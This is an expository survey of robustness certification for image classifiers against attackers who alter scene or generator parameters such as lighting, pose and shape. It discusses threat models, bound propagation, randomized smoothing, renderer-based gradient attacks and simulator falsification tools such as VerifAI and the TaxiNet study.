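# Certifying neural networks against adversaries who control scene or generator parameters

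## What the adversary controls and what a certificate promises

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a neural network gets it wrong, although a person would still get it right. The best-known examples are photographs with faint noise added. Engineers can train the network on attacked images, but this may not protect it against stronger attacks. They can also prove, for one network and one image, that no alteration within some limit leads to a wrong output. Such a proof is called a certificate, and its value depends on the limit. Most of the literature limits how much each pixel may change. A smaller body of work instead limits changes to the inputs of the process that made the image, such as the angle of a camera, the position of a lamp or the input of an image-generating network.

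### One photograph, two attackers

Suppose a classifier F gives a photograph x₀ of a stop sign its correct label y. A pixel attacker changes the pixel values directly. A parameter attacker instead chooses a number θ from a range Θ, such as an angle between −30 and 30 degrees. A process g then turns the photograph and the angle into a new image g(x₀, θ), which goes to the classifier. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) defines its adversary this way and notes that the adversary controls only the parameter.

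A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can change. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) expresses it as constraints on the altered input, which must belong to an admissible set, lie within some distance of the original, and produce the behaviour the attacker wants (any wrong label, or a particular one). The paper treats knowledge separately. A white-box attacker has access to the network's internals, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. This distinction matters less for certificates, because a proof about every input in a set holds whatever the attacker knows. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certification methods, accordingly assumes the strongest case, an adversary with full knowledge of the network.

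For the pixel attacker, the admissible set is usually a pixel norm-ball, meaning all images whose pixel values differ from x₀ by at most a set amount ε. A norm, written ‖·‖, fixes how to measure the difference. The largest-change norm takes the biggest change to any single pixel; the Euclidean norm squares all the changes, adds them up and takes the root. For the parameter attacker, the parameter set Θ fixes what they may choose, and the image set is everything g can produce from it. The two robustness properties are then:

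Pixel robustness: F(x) = y for every image x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε.

Parameter robustness: F(g(x₀, θ)) = y for every θ in Θ.

A certificate is a proof of one of these statements. Both are local, meaning that they concern a single starting image. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) defines the pixel property slightly differently, requiring the network to keep the label it gave x₀, even if that label is wrong. The two definitions agree whenever the network classifies x₀ correctly. Papers therefore tend to report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the method certifies.

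The pixel attacker is a special case of the parameter attacker. If θ contains one number per pixel, g adds those numbers to the photograph, and Θ is a ball, the parameter property becomes the pixel property. The difference is therefore in the shape of the image set and in how many numbers the attacker chooses. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, use the term "perturbation set" for both, and define it informally as the images that count as equivalent to x₀. Someone has to decide which images count as equivalent, and a proof cannot correct a bad decision.

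### Where the images come from

A generator is any map from parameters to an image, and the literature uses three kinds.

The simplest is a formula. To rotate a photograph, a program works out where each pixel of the new image came from in the old one. That place rarely falls exactly on a pixel, so the program blends the nearest ones, and this blending makes rotation harder to certify than it looks. Brightness is simpler still, but even random changes to it can do harm. In *TSS*, Li and colleagues changed brightness at random within ±40%, and the accuracy of a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, fell from 74.4% to 21.8%.

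A renderer is a program that computes a picture from a description of the shapes in a scene, their colours and positions, the lights and the camera. It doesn't need an original photograph, so g(θ) replaces g(x₀, θ). *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) used a renderer called Redner, which also computes how the picture responds to a small change in each parameter. *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Hamdi and Ghanem, 2019) rendered a teapot and found that a small change in viewing angle reduced one well-known classifier's confidence from 100% to almost 0.

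Some changes have no convenient formula, and building a 3D model of every scene would be impractical, so researchers train the generator instead. Wong and Kolter took an existing dataset of scenes photographed under several kinds of lighting and trained a network to turn one photograph of a scene into another. The network takes the photograph and a latent code, a list of numbers much shorter than the image, whose meaning emerges during training. The parameter set is a ball of latent codes, {θ : ‖θ‖ ≤ ε}, and the image set consists of the images the network produces from the photograph and these codes.

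A vandal at a road junction turns the sign or shines a lamp at it, and a real camera, not a renderer, captures the image. The renderer is the analyst's model of that physical act. Jain and colleagues define their process as one "modeling rendering, simulation, or camera capture", which includes both cases. Dreossi and colleagues do describe an attacker who has a renderer, though this is probably best read as a description of how an analyst searches for failures. A generator that stands in for a real camera during verification is a surrogate, and the difference between its output and what a real sensor would record is the fidelity gap. The certificate covers only the surrogate's images. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, acknowledge that a guarantee based on a learned generator is only as good as the network that defines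 it.

Sometimes the attacker runs the generator. Suppose an online identity check accepts uploaded portraits, and someone uses a generative model to adjust the age or expression of a face until the check fails. The edited file is g(θ) itself, with no camera in between. *TSS* mentions a case outside vision, in which a generative network alters a limited set of a malicious program's features so that the program evades a detector and still works. In such cases, the fidelity gap closes only if the analyst has certified the same generator that the attacker uses. An attacker who can upload any file could also edit its pixels afterwards, so anyone using the parameter model needs to explain why they would not.

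In all these cases the network F and the generator g stay fixed, and the attacker picks θ. Two other attacks break that assumption. One changes the network's weights, the numbers that training sets. An attacker can do this indirectly, by poisoning the training data, which Dreossi and colleagues leave out of their framework and which *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) handles as a verification problem of its own, over changes to the training data. Or the attacker can supply a network with a hidden backdoor. A certificate for the old weights has no bearing on the new ones. (Anyone who goes on to the papers should watch the letter θ, which often stands for the weights, as it does in *SoK*.)

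The other attack is on the simulation software. Someone who alters a renderer so that it never draws glare from a low sun has changed g, and a verifier using that renderer could then produce a valid proof about the wrong images. The defences are ordinary software security measures, such as access control and signed code, and have little to do with the classifier's robustness.

### Brightening a small image

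A small calculation shows how differently the two attackers can change an image. The example is a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the format of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Each pixel has a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white), so the image is a point in a 784-dimensional space. For simplicity, all its values lie between 0.2 and 0.8. The generator adds the same amount θ to every pixel, and the parameter set is the interval from 0 to 0.2.

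As θ grows, the image moves along a straight line, so the image set is a line segment. (If some pixels started above 0.8, they would reach white on the way and the path would bend.) At the far end every pixel has changed by 0.2, so the distance from the original is 0.2 in the largest-change norm and √(784 × 0.2²) = 28 × 0.2 = 5.6 in the Euclidean norm.

A certificate for the pixel norm-ball of radius 0.2, in the largest-change norm, covers the whole segment, but it also covers images far from it. The ball is a 784-dimensional cube, and the segment runs from its centre to one of its 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. Another corner is the original with checkerboard noise, which adds 0.2 to every other pixel and subtracts 0.2 from the rest. This image is exactly as far from the original as the brightest image is, 0.2 in the largest-change norm and 5.6 in the Euclidean norm. The point on the segment closest to it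 in Euclidean distance is the original itself, because brightening the original by any amount increases that distance.

So the certificate for the ball implies the certificate for the segment, but it proves far more than is needed for brightness changes, which makes it harder to obtain. A change of 0.2 is 51 steps on the usual scale of 255 grey levels, whereas one of the pixel benchmarks described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) allows a single step, on small colour images. A proof for a ball as large as 0.2 may be impossible because the network does fail somewhere inside it.

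The Euclidean distance grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so the problem is worse for larger images. Li, Weber and colleagues, in *Transformation-Specific Smoothing for Robustness Certification*, report a distance of about 39 for a 10% brightening of an ImageNet photograph. A person would hardly notice the change, but a norm-ball large enough to contain it would also contain many unrecognisable images. The main drawback of certifying parameters is that a proof for the segment does not establish what happens under noise.

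### What counts as a proof

A tester could try the brightness levels 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.2. This is falsification, the search for a parameter value at which the system fails. A single failure proves that the system isn't robust over this range. If the tester finds none, the system could still fail at an untested value, because even a single parameter has infinitely many values between the ones tried.

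A verifier is a program that tries to close those gaps. It returns a proof, a counterexample, or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the standard definitions: a verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Soundness makes a certificate worth having. If a verifier is incomplete, its failure to certify an image does not show that an attack exists. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Sidibomma, 2026) gives an example of a robust input that one incomplete verifier rejects and another certifies.

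Complete verification is computationally hard (NP-complete for the usual kind of network), so running times can rise steeply as networks grow, and much of the field accepts "unknown" as an answer. The organisers of the 2025 competition gave priority to avoiding wrong results. Kaulen and colleagues report that it awarded 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and nothing for "unknown", and deducted 150 points for a wrong result.

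Most sound verifiers rely on bound propagation: computing, layer by layer, limits that a network's values cannot exceed over a set of inputs. In its plainest form every input starts with a lower limit l and an upper limit u. A layer multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds constants b, and the new limits are

lower = W⁺l + W⁻u + b, upper = W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. Most networks then replace negative values by zero, and the limits follow suit. If at the end the lower limit on the score for the correct label exceeds the upper limit on every other score, no input in the set can produce a wrong answer, and that is the certificate.

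The method is sound, but the limits can be very loose. Suppose a unit in the first layer computes the difference between two neighbouring pixels, as edge detectors do. Brightening every pixel equally doesn't change this difference. But a verifier that starts from separate limits on each pixel lets each one rise independently by anything from 0 to 0.2, so the difference appears to vary by up to 0.2 in either direction. After a few layers, the limits can be useless. A verifier that starts from θ and keeps it as a symbol gets (a + θ) − (b + θ) = a − b, which is exact.

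Wu and colleagues build on this idea for learned generators. They join the generator and classifier into one network, so they can analyze a simple ball of latent codes instead of a complicated set of images. The competition includes problems of this form. One joins a network that draws a vehicle at a chosen distance to another that estimates the distance. The combined network has five inputs, while a pixel problem in the same competition has up to 150,528. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, propagates linear expressions of this kind and, when the resulting bounds are too loose, splits the problem into smaller cases and retries.

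Certificates obtained in this way are deterministic, meaning that they hold with certainty. A probabilistic certificate holds except with a small stated probability of error. Li and colleagues' *SoK* gives 99.9% as a typical confidence level. The usual method is randomized smoothing, which replaces the classifier with its majority vote over randomly noised copies of the input. This vote changes slowly as the input shifts, so a large majority at one image guarantees the same winner nearby. The program cannot count the vote exactly and has to estimate it from a sample, and an unlucky sample can yield a false certificate. The remaining 0.1% is the chance of drawing such a sample, not the share of parameter values that defeat the classifier. *PROVEN* (2018) uses the term differently, for a certificate about the probability that the label survives random noise, which is a weaker guarantee against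 an adversary who chooses the perturbation.

A deterministic certificate is certain only about the network as a mathematical function, and computers round when they evaluate that function. In double precision, with rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes out as 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes out as 1. Szász and colleagues exploited such differences to build networks with backdoors that respond to the precision or order of the machine's arithmetic, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. That attack requires control of the weights, which the parameter attacker does not have, but the mismatch between the function in the proof and the program on the machine also exists for networks that nobody has tampered with.

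## 2017 to 2019: attacks on the scene instead of the image

Interest in attackers who control scene parameters grew between 2017 and 2019, as several research groups argued that pixel noise was the wrong thing to defend against. They built attacks that changed lighting, shape and pose to show that image classifiers failed under these changes too. The attacks could find failures but could not prove that a classifier had none.

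### The complaint about pixel noise

A pixel in a photograph records light from a lamp or the sun that bounced off a surface into the camera. Moving the lamp changes thousands of pixels together, but noise that alters each pixel separately has no such physical cause. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018) made this argument in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, and added that defences against pixel noise work only on unrealistic images. They proposed limiting how much the lighting or the object's shape can change, instead of how much the pixels can change. Changes to lighting or shape can alter pixels greatly and still leave a realistic image. In their example, relit and reshaped objects still looked fairly realistic when the largest change to any pixel value was about 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, while images with pixel noise of that size did not.

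*Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2017) had already tested whether changes to a scene could produce the pixel noise that fools a network. The researchers searched for changes in surface direction, lighting and material that would make a renderer reproduce the noise, but the search did not reduce the mismatch between the rendered image and the noisy one. They acknowledge that it may have missed a solution. Repainting the object point by point would reproduce the noise, but a simple movement of an object or lamp probably would not.

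Changing pixels directly also requires access to the camera, so securing the camera defeats the attack, as Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *MeshAdv*. An attacker who reshapes an object does not need that access.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked which real attackers would need pixel noise. In well over fifty defence papers, nearly all of those they surveyed, the attacker was given a random photograph and allowed to make a small change, as measured by some norm. They looked for a product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable, and found no compelling example. Someone who streams a pirated boxing match has to get past an automatic copyright filter, but can crop the picture because the audience will put up with it. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop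 sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

Norms are also a poor measure of how visible a change is. Shifting an image by one pixel is a subtle change to a person, but for most images it is a large one in any of the usual norms. To show what a norm-based defence does not protect against, Gilmer and colleagues attacked the best-defended MNIST classifier of the time, which was trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They altered only the background, with no limit on the size of the changes, so that the digit stayed readable, and the defence failed completely. When they instead drew a line across the image at a random angle, they needed a median of six tries to find an error.

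None of this automatically favours attacks on lighting or pose. Gilmer and colleagues want every threat model to come with a real system and a plausible attacker, and a vandal who could knock over a stop sign would probably not optimize the light around it. Xiao and colleagues made a similar objection to Liu's work, calling lighting attacks less realistic in open environments. The better reason to care about lighting and pose is probably that they change without any attacker, so a classifier can fail just because the sun is low.

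### Why the norm-ball survived

Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, had helped introduce the norm-ball test, and the paper explains that he and his colleagues meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. An image close enough to a labelled photograph should keep its label, so a program can score millions of altered images without a person checking what they show. The test needs no 3D model, and two laboratories that use the same dataset, norm and radius can compare their results. Liu and colleagues concede that this simplicity is attractive. For a scene attack, someone has to choose a renderer and a parameter set, and then decide whether a school bus seen from below still counts as recognisable.

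On this view, robustness within the norm-ball is a minimum requirement. A network that changes its answer because of invisible noise has a defect, whether or not a criminal would exploit it, and Goodfellow noted that basic research on such defects may later help security. His co-authors held that a classifier with errors over a larger volume of inputs should be easier to attack. He disagreed, replying that the volume is usually irrelevant and that it matters more whether an attacker can find an error easily, repeat it and use it against other networks.

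Passing the minimum test has told people little about other attacks. Gilmer and colleagues report that the best defences against pixel noise did not carry over to other attacks. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues found the same for rotated and shifted images in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), and adding pixel noise to a rotation lowered accuracy more than either did alone. Later attacks also broke 18 defences that had seemed strong when their inventors tested them, so even the comparisons were less reliable than they looked. Certificates solve that last problem because a proof doesn't depend on how hard anyone searched for an attack.

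### Working backwards through a renderer

Suppose the attacker controls a lamp, and θ holds the numbers that describe its position and brightness. One round of a gradient attack goes like this:

1. Render the image x = g(θ), run the network on it and compute a loss C, a number that rises as the network's confidence in the correct label falls.
2. Work backwards through the network to get ∂C/∂xᵢ, the effect on the loss of a small change in pixel i. A pixel attacker can stop here and adjust the pixels.
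3. Work backwards through the renderer to get ∂xᵢ/∂θⱼ, the effect on pixel i of a small change in parameter j.
4. Combine the two with the chain rule, and move each parameter a small step η in the direction that raises the loss:

∂C/∂θⱼ = Σᵢ (∂C/∂xᵢ)(∂xᵢ/∂θⱼ), θⱼ ← θⱼ + η ∂C/∂θⱼ.

If the step takes θ outside the parameter set, the attacker moves θ to the nearest allowed value. The rounds continue until the label changes or the attacker gives up.

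The sum over pixels makes scene attacks weaker than pixel attacks. Suppose that, in the 28 by 28 image from the brightening example, raising a pixel's value increases the loss at a rate of 0.01 for half of the pixels and decreases it at the same rate for the other half. A pixel attacker who may change each pixel by 0.2 can raise the first half and lower the second, which increases the loss by about 784 × 0.01 × 0.2 ≈ 1.57. A brightness attacker has to change all the pixels the same way, so the effects cancel and the loss does not change.

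Step 3 requires a differentiable renderer, which can compute these derivatives. They are easy to compute for a lamp shining on a matte surface, because the brightness of each point varies smoothly with the angle between the surface and the light. They are harder to compute at an object's outline, because when the object moves, a pixel there jumps from the object's colour to the background's, and a jump has no useful derivative. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by considering only changes so small that nothing comes into view or disappears. They also assumed matte materials, distant lights and no light bouncing between surfaces. They described the lighting with 147 numbers, 49 for each of three colours, which set the strength of smooth patterns of light around the object (spherical harmonics). Leaving out the finer patterns rules out most unnatural lighting. For shape, they added a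 derivative to the chain, because moving a corner of the object's surface mesh tilts the adjoining triangles, which changes their shading. An attack usually took fewer than ten rounds, or a few seconds.

Many good renderers provide no derivatives. The attacker can then estimate them by rendering the scene twice, with one parameter slightly higher and slightly lower:

∂C/∂θⱼ ≈ [C(θ + δeⱼ) − C(θ − δeⱼ)] / 2δ,

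where δ is a small number and eⱼ means that only parameter j changes. Zeng and colleagues did this with Blender, an open-source 3D program, to attack colour, position, rotation and lighting. Each estimate costs two renderings per parameter. An object's position and orientation take six numbers, so one step needs 12 renderings. A mesh with 10,000 movable corners has 30,000 coordinates and would need 60,000, which is why shape attacks depend on differentiable renderers. (Zeng and colleagues saved time by updating a random subset of the parameters at each step.)

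When a scene has few parameters, an attacker may not need a differentiable renderer. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tried to make a classifier give 3D objects particular wrong labels by changing only their pose. Random search succeeded in a median of 78% of attempts, and estimating derivatives from pairs of renderings succeeded in 92%. A differentiable renderer succeeded in 32%. The settings were not quite comparable, but the renderer's approximate gradients were also very noisy.

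### Scene attacks under a pixel limit

Zeng and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two attackers. They trained two image classifiers, the older AlexNet and the newer ResNet-34, to recognise rendered objects from 55 categories. They then attacked the classifiers by changing the pixels, the direction of the object's surface at each point, the lighting, the material, or the last three together. The table gives the share of successful attacks and the typical change per pixel, in thousandths of the brightness range.

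| What the attacker changed | Success, AlexNet | Success, ResNet-34 | Pixel change, AlexNet | Pixel change, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100% | 99.57% | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Surface direction | 89.27% | 88.41% | 10.8 | 9.3 |
| Lighting | 29.61% | 14.16% | 25.8 | 29.3 |
| Material | 18.88% | 3.43% | 25.8 | 55.2 |
| All three physical properties | 94.42% | 94.85% | 18.1 | 16.4 |

The scene attacks succeeded less often than pixel attacks and left more visible traces. Zeng and colleagues attributed this to the coupling of pixels, since one change to the lighting alters many pixels at once. Changing surface direction came close to the pixel attack, which fits this explanation because it gives the attacker two numbers for every pixel, almost as much freedom as changing the pixels themselves. Xiao and colleagues suspected that it could also produce implausible shapes.

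The comparison also favours the pixel attacker. To keep the changes hard to see, Zeng and colleagues cut off any pixel change above 18 brightness levels. That makes the rows of the table comparable, but it excludes the large, realistic changes that Liu and colleagues consider the main advantage of attacking the scene. So the result holds for scene changes that must also be small in pixels, a limit that doesn't apply to a real lamp.

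### Lighting and shape without the pixel limit

Liu and colleagues measured the size of an attack by how much it changed the scene parameters. Their main target was ResNet-101, a standard ImageNet classifier. Under altered lighting, it mislabelled objects as "miniskirt" and "water tower". They reshaped a 3D model of a jaguar so that the classifier called it a cat from one side and a dog from another. They could also fool the classifier using only natural skylight, but successful attacks were harder to find because they could adjust just three parameters.

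An attack on a real object would have to work from more than one position, because a car's camera captures a sign from many angles as the car approaches. Liu and colleagues took 500 views of an object that the classifier had labelled correctly, optimized the attack on some of them and tested it on others. Lighting optimized for a single view fooled the classifier in 29.4% of the new views, and lighting optimized for five views did so in 64.2%. For shape, the rates were 0.6% and 3.6%. Both attacks transferred better to other networks than to other views. Of 5,000 attacks built against a ResNet, the lighting attacks fooled four other classifiers between 43.5% and 81.2% of the time, and the shape attacks between 40.1% and 71.1%.

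Xiao and colleagues had much more success with shape. They used objects with no surface pattern, such as plain models of aeroplanes and chairs, so that the classifier had to rely on shape alone. For each of seven kinds of object, they prepared 72 combinations of camera and lighting under which the classifier initially labelled the object correctly. They then tried to produce each of the six other labels by moving the vertices of the mesh, with a penalty that kept neighbouring vertices moving together. Every attack on the DenseNet classifier succeeded, as did 99.8% of those on Inception-v3. The surface moved most at sharply curved places near the camera, where a tiny displacement tilts the surface a lot and changes its shading.

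Attacks still often failed from new viewpoints. When Xiao and colleagues optimized a shape over five views within a 15-degree range, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label in 67% of unseen views in that range. Over a 60-degree range the rate fell to 28%, and optimizing over 15 views instead of five raised it to 48%. A certificate or an attack that covered only one camera position would therefore leave out much of the problem.

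They also showed 49 people the altered objects for two seconds each and asked them to choose between the correct label and the attacker's. The participants chose the correct label in 99.29% of 3,820 answers. The objects remained recognisable, but it is less certain whether anyone would notice the alteration, because the participants were not comparing the objects with the originals.

### Turning a school bus over

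The pose experiments changed only the object's position and orientation. Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 most realistic, all of them objects found in traffic, such as school buses and fire trucks. Inception-v3 labelled 83.23% of ordinary views correctly, but when the researchers chose poses at random, its median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3.09%. Poor graphics do not explain the drop, because the model's accuracy on ordinary views was slightly higher than its 77.45% on real ImageNet photographs.

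That number depends heavily on the parameter set. The random poses included upside-down vehicles and objects more than three times as far away as in any ordinary view, and most correct answers came from objects close to the camera. A more informative test started from correctly classified poses and changed one parameter at a time. The typical smallest change that caused an error was 8.02 degrees of pitch, 9.17 of roll or 10.31 of yaw, or a sideways shift of two pixels. Because Alcorn and colleagues sampled only 100 new values for each parameter, even smaller changes might cause errors.

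AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 confidently misclassified, and YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different photographs, failed on 75.5% of them. The YOLOv3 result is stronger evidence of a shared weakness, because AlexNet also got a median of 99.67% of random poses of these objects wrong. Training AlexNet on the failing poses reduced its error on those 30 objects to 6.7%, but it still failed 89.2% of the time on new objects of the same kinds. It had apparently learned those particular objects more than how rotation changes an object's appearance in general.

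Engstrom and colleagues used ordinary test images instead of 3D models. They rotated each image by up to 30 degrees and shifted it by up to about 10% of its width or height, so the attacker controlled three numbers, the angle and the two shifts. They tried 31 rotations and five shifts along each axis, 775 combinations per image, and counted an image as correct only if the classifier labelled it correctly under every combination. Accuracy fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet.

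This grid search was a much stronger attack than following the gradient. As the angle and shift vary, the loss rises and falls many times, and a gradient attack climbs the nearest peak and stops there. Pixel attacks rarely have this difficulty, because in practice the peaks they reach tend to be about equally high. Testing rotation with a gradient attack alone is therefore likely to overestimate the network's robustness. A grid search is better, but it doesn't test the angles between its grid points.

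Adding random rotations and shifts to the training images helped only a little on ImageNet, where accuracy under the grid attack reached 34%. Engstrom and colleagues then trained on the worst of ten random transformations of each image and, at test time, took a majority vote over several randomly transformed copies. Their best model reached 56%. The vote gave no guarantee of robustness, but randomized smoothing later used a similar vote to obtain one.

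### From renderings to cameras

Most of this evidence comes from simulation. Xiao and colleagues never manufactured any of their altered objects, but they did render the shapes again in Mitsuba, a slower and more realistic program, with the same camera and lighting. About 60% still received a wrong label, but rarely the one the attacker wanted. This drop came from differences between the two renderers, with no real camera involved. In a separate demonstration, they estimated the camera and lighting of a Mitsuba scene and varied both slightly while optimizing the shape. The classifier then labelled an airliner "hammerhead", as they intended.

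Liu and colleagues tested a defence with a real camera. They projected different patterns of light onto oranges and took 500 photographs. A classifier with ordinary training recognised 4.6% of them. Adding 100 rendered images under random lighting to its training raised this to 40.4%, and using images under adversarial lighting instead raised it to 65.8%. Training on rendered attacks can therefore help with real photographs, at least of oranges in a laboratory, though random lighting accounted for more than half of the gain. Alcorn and colleagues found real photographs on the internet that the classifier had mislabelled and reproduced the poses with their 3D models, which suggests that the pose failures are not just an artefact of the renderer.

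Progress on lighting attacks was slow. *RenderBender* (2024), a survey of attacks that use differentiable renderers, still called lighting underexplored and named only the work of Liu's and Zeng's groups. It attributed the gap to a lack of tools for controlling light realistically across a whole scene. Camera attacks had moved on to neural radiance fields, networks that learn a 3D scene from images and can render it from new angles. The survey describes a 2023 attack by Shahreza and colleagues, who reconstructed a 3D face from the data that a face-recognition system stores about a person, then searched for the camera angle at which the face best impersonated that person. An attacker could show the resulting image to the system on a screen or as a printed photograph.

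Gaussian splatting, a newer technique, represents a scene as a cloud of soft-edged coloured blobs. It is also differentiable, so an attacker can use the same chain rule to alter an object reconstructed from ordinary photographs. Starting from a more lifelike object should narrow the fidelity gap, but the altered blobs may not correspond to anything a person could build. Such an attack is only simulated until someone makes the object and photographs it.

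## 2017 to 2019: simulator testing and the case for proof

An attacker who turns a sign controls one number, and an attacker who also moves a lamp controls a few more. A laptop can classify tens of thousands of images in a few minutes, so it is easy to test many settings of these numbers. Testing finds many failures, and the search tools that researchers built between 2017 and 2019 are still a sensible first step. The case for proof is that a search leaves gaps between the values it tries, and a determined attacker can look there.

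### Searching a simulator

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) tested a simulated car with an automatic emergency brake. Radar measured the distance to any obstacle within 30 metres, and beyond that an image classifier had to detect it. The classifier's input was a colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels, which has 256 to the power of 1,800,000 possible values. That is too many to search, so the researchers described the scene with three numbers: the sideways position of the car ahead, its distance and the brightness of the picture.

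They first simulated the braking twice, once as if the classifier were always right and once as if it were always wrong. If the outcome at a given speed and distance was the same both times, the classifier made no difference. At the remaining speeds and distances, a mistake could cause a crash, so they looked there for scenes that the classifier got wrong. One crash occurred at 25 miles per hour, with the other car 40 metres ahead in the middle of the road and the picture dim. In a similar case, moving the other car to the side of the road prevented the crash.

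Some mistakes were harmless. The Inception-v3 classifier missed the car in one scene, although it classified the neighbouring scenes correctly. That car was less than five metres away, where the brake relied on radar.

Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, turned this kind of search into a general toolkit. The user sets a range for each parameter and states a requirement, such as "the car never comes within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian". The program picks parameter values, runs the simulator and gives the run a score ρ, which for this requirement is

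ρ = (smallest distance during the run) − 2.5 metres.

A negative score is a failure, and a small positive one is a near miss, so similar values are worth testing next. Some of VerifAI's search methods use the scores this way. Others ignore them and pick values at random or spread them evenly over the ranges (a Halton sequence). In one scenario, a simulated car had to steer around traffic cones and a broken-down vehicle. Tests with VerifAI showed that the network could not detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed.

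### What a found failure is good for

A failure described by a few physical parameters is easier to explain than a pattern of pixel noise. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues used VerifAI to test TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network estimates the plane's position from a camera on the wing, and a hand-written controller steers. The researchers ran more than 4,000 simulations with random weather, times of day and starting positions. The plane got within 1.5 metres of the centreline in ten seconds and stayed there in only 55.2% of the simulations, and it left the runway in 9.1%.

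TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning, and it veered off where another runway crossed its own. It was also erratic on clear afternoons, even though the runway was bright and easy to see. The researchers noticed that the plane's shadow entered the picture shortly after noon, and when they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic behaviour disappeared. They also repeated the failed runs, giving the controller the plane's true position instead of the network's estimate. All of these runs succeeded, so the fault lay in the network.

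Retraining on images from the same range of conditions raised the success rate to 82% and made performance consistent throughout the day. A version trained on more evenly spread conditions left the runway in only 0.6% of runs but still did badly at the crossing.

Alcorn's retrained AlexNet had done much better on known failures than on new ones, and Jain and colleagues found a similar but smaller gap. Their attack, which used their differentiable renderer, cut a classifier's accuracy from 98.6% on ordinary renderings to 48.5%. After they retrained the classifier on images from the attack, it was 95% accurate on images made to fool the old network and 87.9% accurate when they attacked it again.

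Simulated failures can also help engineers choose which tests to run on a real vehicle. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) simulated a self-driving car turning right while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. Three numbers described the pedestrian's movement. In about 2% of 1,294 simulations, the car broke the rule that its centre must stay at least 2.5 metres from the pedestrian. The team then tested seven cases with a real car and a dummy on a track in California. The cases that had failed in simulation were unsafe in five of eight runs, including one collision, and those that had been safe in simulation were safe in 14 of 15. Setting up the track and completing about 25 runs took roughly eight people a whole day, so choosing cases well saves a lot of work.

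The match was far from exact, though. In one case, the simulated car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, but the real one came within 1.94 metres. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator was not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

### Three thousand angles without a failure

Suppose a tester picks 3,000 angles at random from a 60-degree range, and the classifier gets every one right. If it failed on a fraction p of the range, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.001. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the classifier fails on at most about 0.1% of the range.

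That sounds reassuring, but suppose the classifier does fail in a band 0.05 degrees wide. The probability that all 3,000 angles miss the band is

(1 − 0.05/60)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.08.

About one tester in twelve would see no failures. An attacker who knows where the band is can cause a failure every time, and one who doesn't will almost certainly find it with 30,000 random tries. The 0.1% limit applies to angles chosen at random, which is not how attackers choose them. It may not apply to ordinary use either, because the angles at which real signs lean aren't spread evenly over 60 degrees.

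How much a narrow band of angles matters depends on the attacker. An attacker who rotates an image on a computer before uploading it can set the angle exactly. A person turning a real sign by hand cannot aim to within 0.05 degrees, but a camera on a passing vehicle would view the sign from a continuous range of angles and might briefly record it at one inside the band.

In a later study of face recognition, a directed search found failures far more often than random testing did. *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models* (Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2022) tested a network that decides whether two pictures show the same person. The network was 99.1% accurate on a standard set of photographs. The test used computer-generated faces, each pictured once from the front and once in profile, and varied 30 numbers that controlled the shape and texture of the face. The network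 correctly matched 99 of 100 random faces. But when a search program learned from the network's scores, in 64 of 100 attempts it found a face that the network failed to match.

Ruiz and colleagues report this as a fall in accuracy from 99% to 36%, which exaggerates the contrast. The 36% is the share of the 100 searches, each up to 200 rounds long, that found no failure, not the share of faces that the network matched. In a harder test with 62 parameters, the search found 51 failures in 12,587 rounds, about four times the rate of random sampling, which found one in 1,000. That comparison rests on a single random failure. Still, a tester who had relied on the 100 random faces would have thought the network much safer than it was.

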